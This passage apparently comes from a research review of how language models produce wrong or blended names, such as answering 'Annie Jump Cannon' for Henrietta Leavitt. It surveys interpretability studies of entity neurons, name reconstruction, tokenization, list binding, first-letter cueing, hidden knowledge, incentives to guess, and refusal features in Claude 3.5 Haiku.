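The injection test is the more convincing of the two. Multiplying an activation by −3 reverses the neuron's effect instead of just removing it, which could disrupt recall even if the model does not normally depend on that neuron. In the injection test, activating the wrong neuron had no effect, so the result depends on which neuron is active. But Yona and colleagues tried up to nine strengths for each entity and reported the best one, so 63.3% is probably too high.

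The same neuron usually responded to misspellings of Obama's name, and another responded to "Paris" in several languages. This suggests that some neurons respond to an entity rather than to a particular spelling. But in the published list of neurons, "Madrid" shares a neuron with the football club "Atlético de Madrid", "Japan" with "Empire of Japan", and "Troy" with "Helen of Troy". The names in each pair end in the same word, and the investigators measured activations at the last token of each name, so at least some of the neurons may respond to the final word of a name.

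The results were also weaker in other model families. The injection test worked for 23 of 37 selected entities in OLMo-7B but only 5 of 40 in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Even in Qwen, entity cells explain how the model gets from a name to facts, whereas the Leavitt question requires it to get from a description to a name. Yona and colleagues did not test whether activating Obama's neuron makes the model write "Barack Obama". Other researchers have found known-entity features, which indicate whether a model recognises a name, but not which name it is.

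### Whether a name is stored whole

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tests whether a model can produce a complete name from a single internal representation. The researchers took names from news articles, copied the activations at each name's last token, and fed them back into the same model without the article. They also added a trained vector that served as an instruction to write out the name. For example, the model had to reconstruct "Mandelbrot" from the activations at the name's last token, "t".

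The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. When Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the articles and trained new instruction vectors, the best-performing model reproduced only 9% of the sequences. The models' success with names therefore did not come only from a general ability to remember the previous few tokens.

A name's frequency mattered more than its length. The researchers sorted the names by number of tokens and by how often each appeared in the Pile, a large text collection used to train some of the models. Common names were easier to reconstruct than rare ones, even when they had the same number of tokens. For common names, the activations at the last token worked almost as if the whole name were a single vocabulary item.

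Morand and colleagues could construct activations for a single position from which a model reproduced almost any name of reasonable length, so the reason cannot be that long names do not fit. A better explanation is that models rarely need to store a name this way when processing text. If an article has mentioned Mandelbrot, attention can fetch the name's earlier tokens when needed, so the model need not pack them all into the last one. When the models were also given the article, the best one reproduced 93% of the names. A name that appears often in training can still become a familiar pattern, however many tokens it has.

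Many of the failures were near misses. Morand and colleagues list 20 that they selected at random from the results of one model, Phi-2, including these:

| Original name | Reconstructed name | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook | Meaning: both are South Korean footballers |
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie | Meaning and form: both are Norwegian winter sports champions, and the names share "Bjorn" |
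| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber | Same surname |
| M. Waugh | J. Waugh | Same surname |
| Berisha | Bushi | Form |
| Lahd | Hlad | Same letters in a different order |
| WARSAW | WAWRZAWA | A nonword that resembles the city's English and Polish names |
| Rangoon | Yangon | Same city, so not really an error |

The list contains semantic substitutions, form-based errors and nonwords, all from the same procedure. These errors suggest that a model's activations can hold part of a name, such as its letters without their order, or can hold the person's nationality and profession without the name.

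But the procedure makes some of these errors more likely. A surname normally comes last, so activations from the last token are most likely to preserve it. That could explain why the model reconstructed "Huber" and "Waugh" correctly but not the first names. A model that answers a question has to write the first name before the surname, so it may not show the same pattern. Training also taught the model to write a name for any input, which encourages guesses. "Lee Dong-kook" is a good guess from "South Korean footballer" alone.

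The same method can show a description turning into a name. When Phi-2 read "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the method decoded "Paris" from the later layers at "Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" from the last layer at "landmark", although the text contains neither name. Morand and colleagues offer this as an illustration, so it shows that a model can assemble a complete name before writing it, but not how often this happens.

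### Completing a name by its spelling

A model that has not assembled the whole name in advance can use the tokens it has already written to work out the rest. Some of the neurons that do this seem to rely on spelling alone.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of MLP neurons that often influence the same predictions. They used ten million prompts to find the groups, then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged. For example, one group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

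An AI model then classified 5,281 of the groups by function. An appendix defines one category as completing a split name from its spelling, where the completions share no meaning. Examples include groups that complete Korean, Scandinavian or Basque surnames. Recalling a fact that is not in the prompt is a separate category.

| Broader class | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts | Layers where the neurons are most common |
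|---|---|---|---|
| Completing split words and names | 8.0% | 6.0% | 0, with a smaller peak at 15 to 17 |
| Recall, copying and calculation | 3.7% | 2.9% | 17 to 22 |

This looks like the distinction between lexical selection and form encoding, with some neurons retrieving the person and others spelling the name. Spelling neurons could also explain "Levitt", because once the model has written "Le", they might complete the surname with a more familiar spelling, whoever the question is about.

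However, the separation between the groups comes partly from the method. Each search assigned every neuron to only one group, even if it helped with both facts and spelling. The first class also includes ordinary words, and the second includes arithmetic, so neither figure describes names alone. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate. Even by their most generous measure, the groups explained part of the prediction for only 10.3% of the new prompts.

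How much spelling a model has to do depends on its tokenizer. Of the 497,583 first names in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, only 23,095 are a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, and 4,052 are a single token in all 12. A tokenizer can encode "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two.

Part of the inequality between groups arises because common and short names are more likely to have their own token. But differences remained after adjusting for frequency and length. The odds of having a single token in at least one tokenizer were 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. Compared with names associated with non-Hispanic White people, the odds were 0.42 times as high for names associated with non-Hispanic Black people and 0.47 times as high for names associated with Hispanic people. However, the adjustment used name frequencies from Florida's voter records,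 which may differ from those in the text used to build tokenizers.

A model has more chances to make a mistake in a name with several tokens. If each token after the first were correct 98% of the time, a model that got the first token right would complete a four-token name correctly in 94% of attempts. We can't yet conclude that models misspell women's names more often than men's, because the tokenizer study did not test recall, and Morand and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity with a name matters more than its number of tokens.

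### How two people can become one name

An invented example shows how often choosing a name step by step could produce a blend, even if the model represents no such person. Suppose a model begins its answer to the Leavitt question with "Henrietta" with a probability of 0.35. It then gives "Leavitt" a probability of 0.75 and "Cannon" 0.25. The probability of the blend is

P(Henrietta Cannon) = 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875.

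The model would give this answer in about 9% of samples and the correct answer, Henrietta Leavitt, in 26% (0.35 × 0.75).

The additive account may explain the 0.25. At the second step, the model still uses the question, which may support both surnames because both women worked at the Harvard Observatory. Suppose it supports them equally, and the "Henrietta" just written adds 1.1 points to the score of "Leavitt". The softmax function turns that lead into a ratio of e^1.1 ≈ 3 to 1, which gives "Cannon" a probability of 0.25. If "Henrietta" instead added 4 points, the probability of "Cannon" would fall to 0.018, and that of the full blended name, "Henrietta Cannon", to 0.6%.

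How often blends occur would then depend on how strongly a first name constrains the surname. If a model first selected one person and then spelled out her name, "Cannon" would almost never follow "Henrietta". Common names seem to work more like single items, so blends should be rarer for famous people than for obscure ones, but none of these studies measured this.

Greedy decoding would not produce the blend in this example, because "Leavitt" is always the more probable surname after "Henrietta". It would produce a blend only if the model gave the wrong surname a higher probability than the right one.

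### Names already in the prompt

A model can also give a wrong name when the right one is in the prompt. If the prompt lists people and what each of them likes, the model has to bind each name to the right item. Answering with another name from the list would be the closest match to a human exchange error such as "a laboratory in our own computer", because the wrong word comes from the prompt in one case and from the speaker's own sentence in the other.

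Models are good at copying names that appear in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues found a group of seven neurons that helps Llama-3.1-8B repeat a name from earlier in the text. When they removed this group, the model continued with "location" instead of repeating "Delta" from the file name "Delta.exe". So when names are in the prompt, a model is probably more likely to choose the wrong one than to misspell the right one.

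In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models make this choice. In their main example, one prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the final position of the second prompt into the run on the first. The model's new answer depends on which information those activations carry.

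| Information in the copied activations | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| Position: the answer is in the second pair | jam |
| Cue: the answer belongs with "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer: the answer is the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the choice | tea |

All three kinds of information mattered in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, it accounted for about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups.

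Word order determines which of the other two signals helps. Attention can only look back at earlier text, so in "Tim loves tea" the activations at "Tim" cannot contain "tea". When asked who loves tea, the model therefore cannot find "Tim" by searching for a name marked with "tea". It has to rely more on a pointer to "Tim" that it set up when it read "tea". The model can use "Tim" directly as a cue when asked what Tim loves.

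Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of the candidate in group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_cue × [i = c] + w_ptr × [i = r].

Here p, c and r are the groups indicated by position, cue and pointer, and each w is the strength of a signal. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on group p, with a width σ that is larger in the middle of the list. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using position alone gave 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating all candidates as equally likely.

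The width of the curve explains why neighbours are easy to confuse. If w_pos is 10 and σ is 0.5, the position signal alone makes the right candidate about 1,000 times as likely as the one next to it. With a σ of 3, the right candidate is only 7% more likely. If the cue adds 4 points to the right candidate, it becomes about 59 times as likely as its neighbour. An error would therefore require both a blurred position signal and a cue or pointer too weak to correct it.

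The resemblance to human exchanges is limited. The model gives just one wrong answer, so no two names trade places. In human exchanges, the two words usually belong to the same class. The formula cannot show whether models follow this rule, even when they confuse two people in a list, because it compares only candidates with the same role, such as one drink with another. Distance also seems to affect the errors differently. Garrett's word exchanges usually crossed a phrase boundary, whereas the models' confusion was concentrated among neighbouring groups.

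The experiments also created conflicts between the three signals, which normally agree. The results show which mistakes a model would make if nothing corrected its position signal, but not how often it swaps names without interference. Longer texts may make such swaps more likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, the cue weakened and the position signal became blurrier. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable position signal for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

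## Does the model hold the right name when it gives a wrong one?

A model that answers the Leavitt question with "Annie Jump Cannon" may never have learned who made the discovery, or it may have learned Leavitt's name but failed to produce it. Three studies from late 2026 borrow from research on people struggling to recall a word. Two cue language models with the start of a missing answer, and the third looks for the missing name in a model's activations.

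When given a cue, a model can produce many of the answers it had missed, but it is harder to tell whether it recalled them or worked them out from the cue.

### A first letter after 21 failures

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the matching words. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers had a language model reword the definitions so that the six models could not simply complete memorised dictionary entries.

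Each model had 21 attempts at every word, one with greedy decoding and 20 sampled at temperature 1. It failed on a word if no attempt contained an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English definitions and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a word that appears in 10% of samples will be missing from all 20 about 12% of the time.

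Xia and colleagues then offered the right word among four options, in four different orders. Among the failures with a clear result, the models recognised about 11 words for every one they did not in English, and about five for every one in Chinese. But a model can pass this test by working out which option fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that partly fitted, the models they tested consistently chose that word in 28% to 41% of cases.

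The main test therefore offered no options. The researchers asked for each missing word again, with 20 new samples, and gave no hint, the correct first letter, or a wrong one. For Chinese, the hint was the first character.

| Second attempt | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
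| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The plain retry shows how many words the model would have got right by luck, so the correct letter accounts for a gain of about 50 percentage points in English. The drop after a wrong letter is less informative, because a model that follows the hint can't give the right word even if it has the word stored.

In one unusually clear case, the definition described the belief that a country should conduct its foreign relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times, although it picked "unilateralism" from the four options regardless of their order. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never did so in the plain retry or when given a wrong first letter. "Isolationism" is a semantic substitution, the same kind of error as naming Cannon instead of Leavitt.

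The Chinese result is weaker, even though the first character is often half of the word and so a larger hint. This could mean the models had not learned many of the Chinese words. But some words may have been rarer than they seemed, because the definitions came from a Taiwanese dictionary while the frequency data used to select some of the words came from mainland China.

The Chinese result also depends more than the English one on how strictly the researchers tested recognition. In one version, the models had to choose among harder options and define the word correctly. Words that passed both tests outnumbered those that failed the harder choice by 3.9 to 1 in English but only 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. When the researchers also counted unclear results and wrong definitions as failures of recognition, the Chinese ratio fell to 0.65 to 1, while the English ratio stayed above 1 to 1. The researchers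 describe Chinese as a boundary case.

### The first token of the right answer

Sok and colleagues gave a more direct cue by writing the first token of the right answer into the model's response and letting the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English trivia and web search questions. Their main results exclude single-token answers, which the cue would give away completely.

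The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of a model's errors, and between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. The cue also turned 4% to 37% of right answers into wrong ones and did the most harm in the smallest model, but every model was still more accurate overall with the cue.

The gain depended on which token the researchers supplied. A random token lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference in the one model they tried it on.

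Suppose a model starts its answer with "Henrietta" with probability 0.01, then continues with "Leavitt" with probability 0.9. The full name has a probability of 0.009 and will be missing from 21 samples about 83% of the time. But if the researchers write "Henrietta" into the answer, greedy decoding gives "Leavitt" every time. The cue therefore tests whether the model can continue from the right start, however unlikely it was to choose that start.

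Sok and colleagues also recorded where the right first token had ranked among all the tokens the model could have chosen.

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Errors corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

In the first row, the model had started the name correctly and gone wrong later, as it would in a blend such as "Henrietta Cannon". The cue added no information, so almost none of these errors changed. In the second row, the right start was among the model's leading candidates, and the cue mostly decided between closely ranked candidates.

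The last row is harder to interpret. A model might hold a complete name even though it ranks more than a thousand other tokens above its start. Or the cue might have given the model enough information to guess the name.

### Retrieval or constrained search

A person who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known the answer. A model might do the same by searching for a familiar word that fits both the question and the cue.

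In an invented example, a model has learned only that a woman at the Harvard Observatory discovered the period-luminosity relation. It gives Annie Jump Cannon a probability of 50%, Williamina Fleming 30%, Leavitt 15% and Antonia Maury 5%. If it is then told that the surname begins with "L", only Leavitt remains, so the model gives the right answer even though it had never connected her with the discovery.

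Xia and colleagues tried several ways to separate retrieval from this kind of search. In one, they wrote definitions for invented words and gave four models each definition with the word's first letter. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they do not simply assemble letters to match the hint. However, the prompt asked for a real word, and a search among known words would not produce an invented one either.

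The researchers also gave the models the first letters of decoys, real words that partly fitted the definition but were wrong answers. Four models produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of the English definitions when given its first letter, and the right word for 53% to 73% of the same definitions when given that word's first letter. A search for words that match the definition and the letter would also favour the right word, because it fits the definition better.

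Comparing only decoys and right words that fit equally well removes this advantage. In English, the models still produced the right word more often (61.8% of cases, against 32.9% for the decoy). This is the best evidence in the study that the models did more than look for a word that fit. But it comes from only 44 definitions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 percentage points. In Chinese, there was almost no difference (32.0% and 30.8%). The right word could also have an advantage because it is more common or often appears near the words in the definition.

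Two other checks count against simple versions of the search explanation:

- **Ambiguous definitions.** If the letter merely selected one of several acceptable answers, it should help more when a definition fits several words. Three annotators confirmed that 330 of 640 English definitions had a single answer. The letter raised production by 50.5 percentage points for these and by 50.1 for the others.
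- **Common first letters.** If the letter worked only by ruling out other words, it should help most when few words start with it. The models recovered 65% of words with the rarest first letters and 56% of those with the most common ones. This small difference could be due to chance.

Neither result excludes a search that relies mostly on the definition and uses the letter only to reject a plausible wrong answer. With the letter, the models also recovered 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. Either the recognition test misses much of what models know, or some recoveries are guesses. Xia and colleagues conclude that their controls cannot distinguish retrieval from constrained search.

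Sok and colleagues approached the problem with what they call a crossed-cue control:

1. They selected questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely candidates, meaning the top tokens that together had 95% of the probability.
2. They paired questions that asked for the same type of answer, such as two questions about places.
3. They gave each question both its own right first token and its partner's, which could not begin a correct answer.
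4. They compared how confidently the model continued from each token, measured by the entropy of the tokens that followed.

The main comparison used pairs in which the model gave the two tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7. If a cue only indicated how the answer starts, a model asked about the 1900 Olympics should complete "L" as "London" as confidently as it completes "P" as "Paris". Every token was right for one question and wrong for its partner, so tokens that are easy to continue in any context, such as "Leon" in "Leonardo", could not bias the result.

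Right and wrong tokens changed the model's answer about equally often, in 74% and 78% of cases respectively for Llama-3.1 8B. A changed answer is therefore no sign that the model holds a better one. But all four models in this test were more confident after the right token than after the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This preference is reliable but modest. Suppose a model always prefers the right token when it has relevant knowledge and otherwise prefers one of the two tokens at random. If it has relevant knowledge on a share k of the questions, it will prefer the right token on k + (1 − k)/2 of them. A preference of 60% to 67% then corresponds to relevant knowledge on about 20% to 33% of the questions.

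A model may also have relevant information without having stored the answer. If it loosely associates Paris with 1900, it would continue "P" more confidently than "L". The crossed-cue control therefore shows that the models often have information linking the question to the right answer, but not that they have stored the complete fact.

Asking the model to reason, instead of giving it a cue, avoids revealing part of the answer. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B and 70B reason step by step 16 times about each question. Among the errors that the cue had corrected, at least one attempt was right for 77% with the 8B model and 62% with the 70B model, compared with 59% and 47% of all errors. The models could therefore produce many of the recovered answers without the cue, although some of the correct attempts may have been lucky guesses.

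A model can sometimes produce the right answer without being able to select it. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B start its answer with each letter and digit in turn. For 64% of questions, at least one of the 36 candidates was right. But choosing among them by the model's own probabilities raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%.

The researchers examined the questions where the model's own answer began with the wrong character. In 83% of them, the model continued the right character more confidently than most of the others, but in only 40% did it continue the right character more confidently than its own wrong choice. In the Leavitt example, the model would favour "Henrietta" over an arbitrary name but would usually still favour "Annie" over "Henrietta".

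### Do the results apply to people's names?

Xia and colleagues excluded proper names because psychologists have found that people recall them differently from other words. Their figure of 61.6% therefore describes ordinary English nouns.

They also tried the cue on 300 facts that did not involve dictionary definitions: 120 world capitals, 90 chemical elements and 90 products of two-digit numbers. A correct cue recovered 2.0% of the answers that the models recognised but had failed to produce, and a wrong cue recovered 1.3%. The researchers' explanation is that a model can calculate a product from the question, so it has no stored word to retrieve.

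This explanation does not apply to capitals, which are proper names and can't be calculated. Even so, the result may not show that cueing fails for names. Each of the four models failed on 96 to 101 of the 300 facts, which is close to the number of multiplication problems. If most failures were products, the models missed too few capitals for the test to show whether a first letter would have helped.

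Of the 13,635 questions Sok and colleagues used, 4,107 asked for a person's name, but the researchers don't report separately how many errors the cue corrected on those questions.

The first token of a person's name can also reveal much more than its first letter does. If the tokenizer has a token for "Henrietta", the cue gives away the whole first name. A model trained on text about an astronomer named Henrietta Leavitt could then complete the name without having learned what she discovered. Across all types of answer, longer first tokens produced larger gains, as we would expect if the information in the cue mattered.

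However, the cue helped more when several answers in the dataset began with it than when it could identify the answer by itself. Sok and colleagues compared its success with the best result available from the model's own candidates. When the right first token was not among those candidates, the cue beat that result by about 8 percentage points if only one answer in the dataset began with the token, and by 10 to 16 points if between 2 and 20 did. The model must have used the question to choose among those answers. But a dataset contains only a small fraction of the names a model knows, so a token that begins several answers in the dataset could still be a strong clue when combined with the question.

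Cues can also cause near-miss names. When the researchers started the answer with only its first letter, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. In one case, the model switched from George Carlin to Gore Vidal. It normally writes "George" as a single token, so a separate "G" leads it towards names that its tokenizer splits after the first letter. The tokenizer explains this error better than confusion between the two men does.

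The model's accuracy rose by 10.5 points when it could choose only tokens that began with the right letter but didn't have to write that letter separately. Giving a model the first letter can therefore help, but only if the model can still split the name into its usual tokens.

### Answers that repeated sampling misses

Earlier research on hidden knowledge measured a model's knowledge without giving it part of the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how reliably it scores right answers above wrong ones. They compared scores based on the model's internal computations with scores based on its output.

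In three open models, the internal measure showed on average 40% more knowledge than the external one. In the most extreme cases, Gekhman and colleagues found that a model could rank the right answer above every wrong one and still not produce it once in 1,000 samples. The true probability of such an answer is very likely below 0.3%. Xia and colleagues drew 20 samples, so an answer that never appeared in them could still have a probability of up to about 14%.

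In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when a model answered wrongly or said it was unsure, the right answer was often among its high-probability candidates.

Checking whether a model scores the right answer above its competitors tests recognition, so it has the same weakness as a multiple-choice test. The model may score the right answer highest because it is the most plausible candidate, without having learned the fact. For example, a description of Leavitt's career might make her a better fit than Cannon even if the model's training data never included who discovered the relation.

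The largest models in the cueing studies were open models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. For stronger commercial models, the best evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they used a passage with a median length of about 100 words. The passage is also a cue, but the researchers selected facts they considered hard to guess from it.

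Their results suggest that recall is the main problem even for facts about obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, a difference of 5 percentage points. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited, a difference of 21 points.

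The direction of the question also affected recall. Calderon and colleagues call a question "reverse" if it asks for whatever the passage mentioned first. If a biography introduces Leavitt and then describes her discovery, asking who made the discovery is a reverse question. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but reverse questions about only 74%. In multiple-choice tests, models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

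Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the leading models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning only improved the models' guesses, we would expect a smaller difference. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inference could explain part of the difference, because a model that has not encoded one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

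### Looking for the name in the activations

None of these tests shows whether a model had the name ready before receiving a cue. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for signs of the name in the activations of three small open models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. The study used 200 common objects rather than people. Each description left out the object's name, and language models wrote the main descriptions.

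One measure compared the activations after a description with those after the right name and ten other names. The score was 1 if the right name was the closest match, 1/2 if it was the second closest, and so on. Chance would give an average of 0.27. In the best layers, the models averaged between 0.73 and 0.91.

Activation patching also gave a positive result. Cárdenas Piepereit copied the activations from a description into a prompt with no real description. When copied halfway through the models, these activations made the right name at least 800 times as probable as activations from descriptions of other objects did. By the criteria Cárdenas Piepereit had set in advance, all three models had information about the name with all three sets of descriptions.

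Further checks weakened this conclusion. The patch had copied the activations at every position in the description, which comes close to giving the model the description itself. A fairer comparison copied activations from the description of a similar object. The right name was only about 2 to 47 times as probable with the right object's activations as with the similar object's.

Copying only the activations at the final position, where the name begins, had almost no effect halfway through the models. With the main descriptions, it made the right name at most 16% more probable than copying activations from unrelated descriptions did, and no more probable than copying those from a similar object. A clear advantage over a similar object appeared only about three-quarters of the way through, where the right name was 2 to 72 times as probable. A third method, which inserted the activations into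 another prompt to test whether the model could put them into words, scored close to chance in two models and only slightly above it in the third.

The high similarity scores may also reflect an object's meaning instead of its name. The ten competing names were about as familiar and as long as the right one, but usually belonged to unrelated objects. So activations that contained only "something to sleep in that hangs between trees" would be closer to those after "hammock" than to those after "stapler". Removing the activation directions most closely tied to the name's tokens barely lowered the highest scores, for example from 0.903 to 0.896 in SmolLM2. This suggests that the measure depends little on the name's form.

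Cárdenas Piepereit then compared objects that a model could name with objects it failed to name but could match to the right description, using 15 to 34 matched pairs per model. Similarity scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Patching had a weaker effect for the missing names, by a factor of about 5 to 12 compared with activations from unrelated descriptions. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the name was reduced but not absent.

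A second comparison tested whether the models represented a description and its paraphrase as consistently when they couldn't name the object as when they could. Phi-3-mini did, within the margin set in advance. SmolLM2 seemed less consistent when it couldn't name the object, but this result did not hold up in further checks. The study did not include the planned tests with first letters and syllables as cues, so it can't show whether information about a missing name makes a cue more likely to succeed.

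### Can models report that they know a missing word?

Xia and colleagues also tested whether models can tell that they know a word they can't produce, as people in a tip-of-the-tongue state can. A model could give the word, reply "TOT" if it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or reply "DK" if it didn't know the word.

If these reports were accurate, the model should report "TOT" more often for words it later recognised than for words it didn't. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, where 1 means "TOT" was equally common in both groups. When they asked right after rejecting the model's wrong answer, the ratio was 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.50). When they asked in a new conversation, it was 0.90 (0.74 to 1.09). These results show no sign that the model can tell the two groups apart, though they don't rule out a weak ability to do so.

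When asked in a new conversation, the model may also answer about a different word. One model could produce "adventure" from its definition, but when asked separately for the first letter, it answered "E" because the definition suggested "escapade". Rejecting a wrong answer within the same conversation makes it clearer which word the researchers mean.

How often a model reported "TOT" depended mostly on the model. In new conversations about the 1,503 English definitions, Gemma-3-27B did so 4 times and Mistral-7B 1,468 times. The setting also had a large effect. Llama-3.1-70B reported "TOT" only 10 times in new conversations, but when the question came right after a rejected answer, it reported "TOT" for 78% of the missing words it could recognise.

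The models' confidence ratings were no more useful. Before each attempt, the models rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that they could pick the right word from four options. Among the words they then failed to produce, the ratings did not predict which ones they would recognise. The ratings also barely predicted whether the models would produce a word, though the question had asked about recognising it.

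Measurements taken from the models themselves detected failure better. Xia and colleagues scored each measurement by how often it ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. The variation among a model's 20 answers scored 0.73 to 0.81, and a probe on its activations scored 0.58 to 0.72. But the other five models' failure rates on the same word scored 0.86 to 0.93, so the probe may mostly detect that a word is hard for any model.

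None of these measurements reliably separated missing words that a model could recognise from those it could not. A model's own report can be misleading. When the researchers rejected the answer "isolationism" and offered the model that gave it the same three choices, it replied that it did not know the word, but it produced "unilateralism" every time when given the letter "u".

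## Why does a model give a name instead of saying it does not know?

Each time Qwen2.5-72B wrongly answered "isolationism", it could have replied that it didn't know the word. Failures of recall may explain why a model writes "Annie Jump Cannon" instead of "Henrietta Leavitt", but whether it writes a name at all depends on how developers train it and on whether it recognises what the question mentions.

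In an invented example, a model can begin its answer with one of two tokens, "Annie", which has a score of 3, or "I", which begins "I don't know" and has a score of 5. Softmax gives the refusal a probability of 88%. If another signal lowers the refusal's score by 4, "Annie" has a probability of 88% instead. The model then names Cannon, even though the score for "Annie" is still 3.

### The pressure to guess

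Developers train a model first to predict text (pretraining) and then to behave as an assistant (post-training). *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that both stages encourage guessing.

A sentence about a discovery usually names someone, so a model that hasn't learned the name does better in pretraining by spreading its probability over plausible names. Always answering "I don't know" would avoid factual errors, but it would predict the text badly. Kalai and colleagues prove that spreading probability this way leads to errors even if the training text contains none.

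Their clearest case concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday that its training text never gave. Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a text gives birthdays ten times: five times for Einstein, three times for Marie Curie and once each for two obscure chemists. Two of the ten mentions are for people who appear only once, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned will be new. The chemists' birthdays indicate how much is missing, even though the model may remember both perfectly.

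Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on errors, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training statements. δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and is usually small after pretraining. If s is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and there are 100 million statements, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, minus δ, so the model would get at least about 18% of the birthdays wrong.

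Names are less arbitrary than birthdays. If only five women could plausibly have discovered the period-luminosity relation, E is 4 and the second term alone is 0.5, so the formula sets no useful limit. The theorem also concerns facts missing from the training text, but Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had encoded most of the facts they failed to recall.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If "Cannon" has a 40% chance of being right, answering earns 0.4 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the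 same guess would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points and the model would do better to decline.

This explains why a developer who wants high scores might end up with a model that guesses. It doesn't show that benchmarks caused any particular model to guess, and some developers train their models to decline to answer.

### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a 2025 study in Transformer Circuits Thread, Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, and traced how these features influenced one another and the next token.

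When Haiku simply continued a text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. The format of a conversation activates "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the refusal.
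3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress the features that favour refusal.

The question about Batkin also activated features that favour naming a sport, but the refusal features outweighed them. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model recognised the name and answered "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features' activations.

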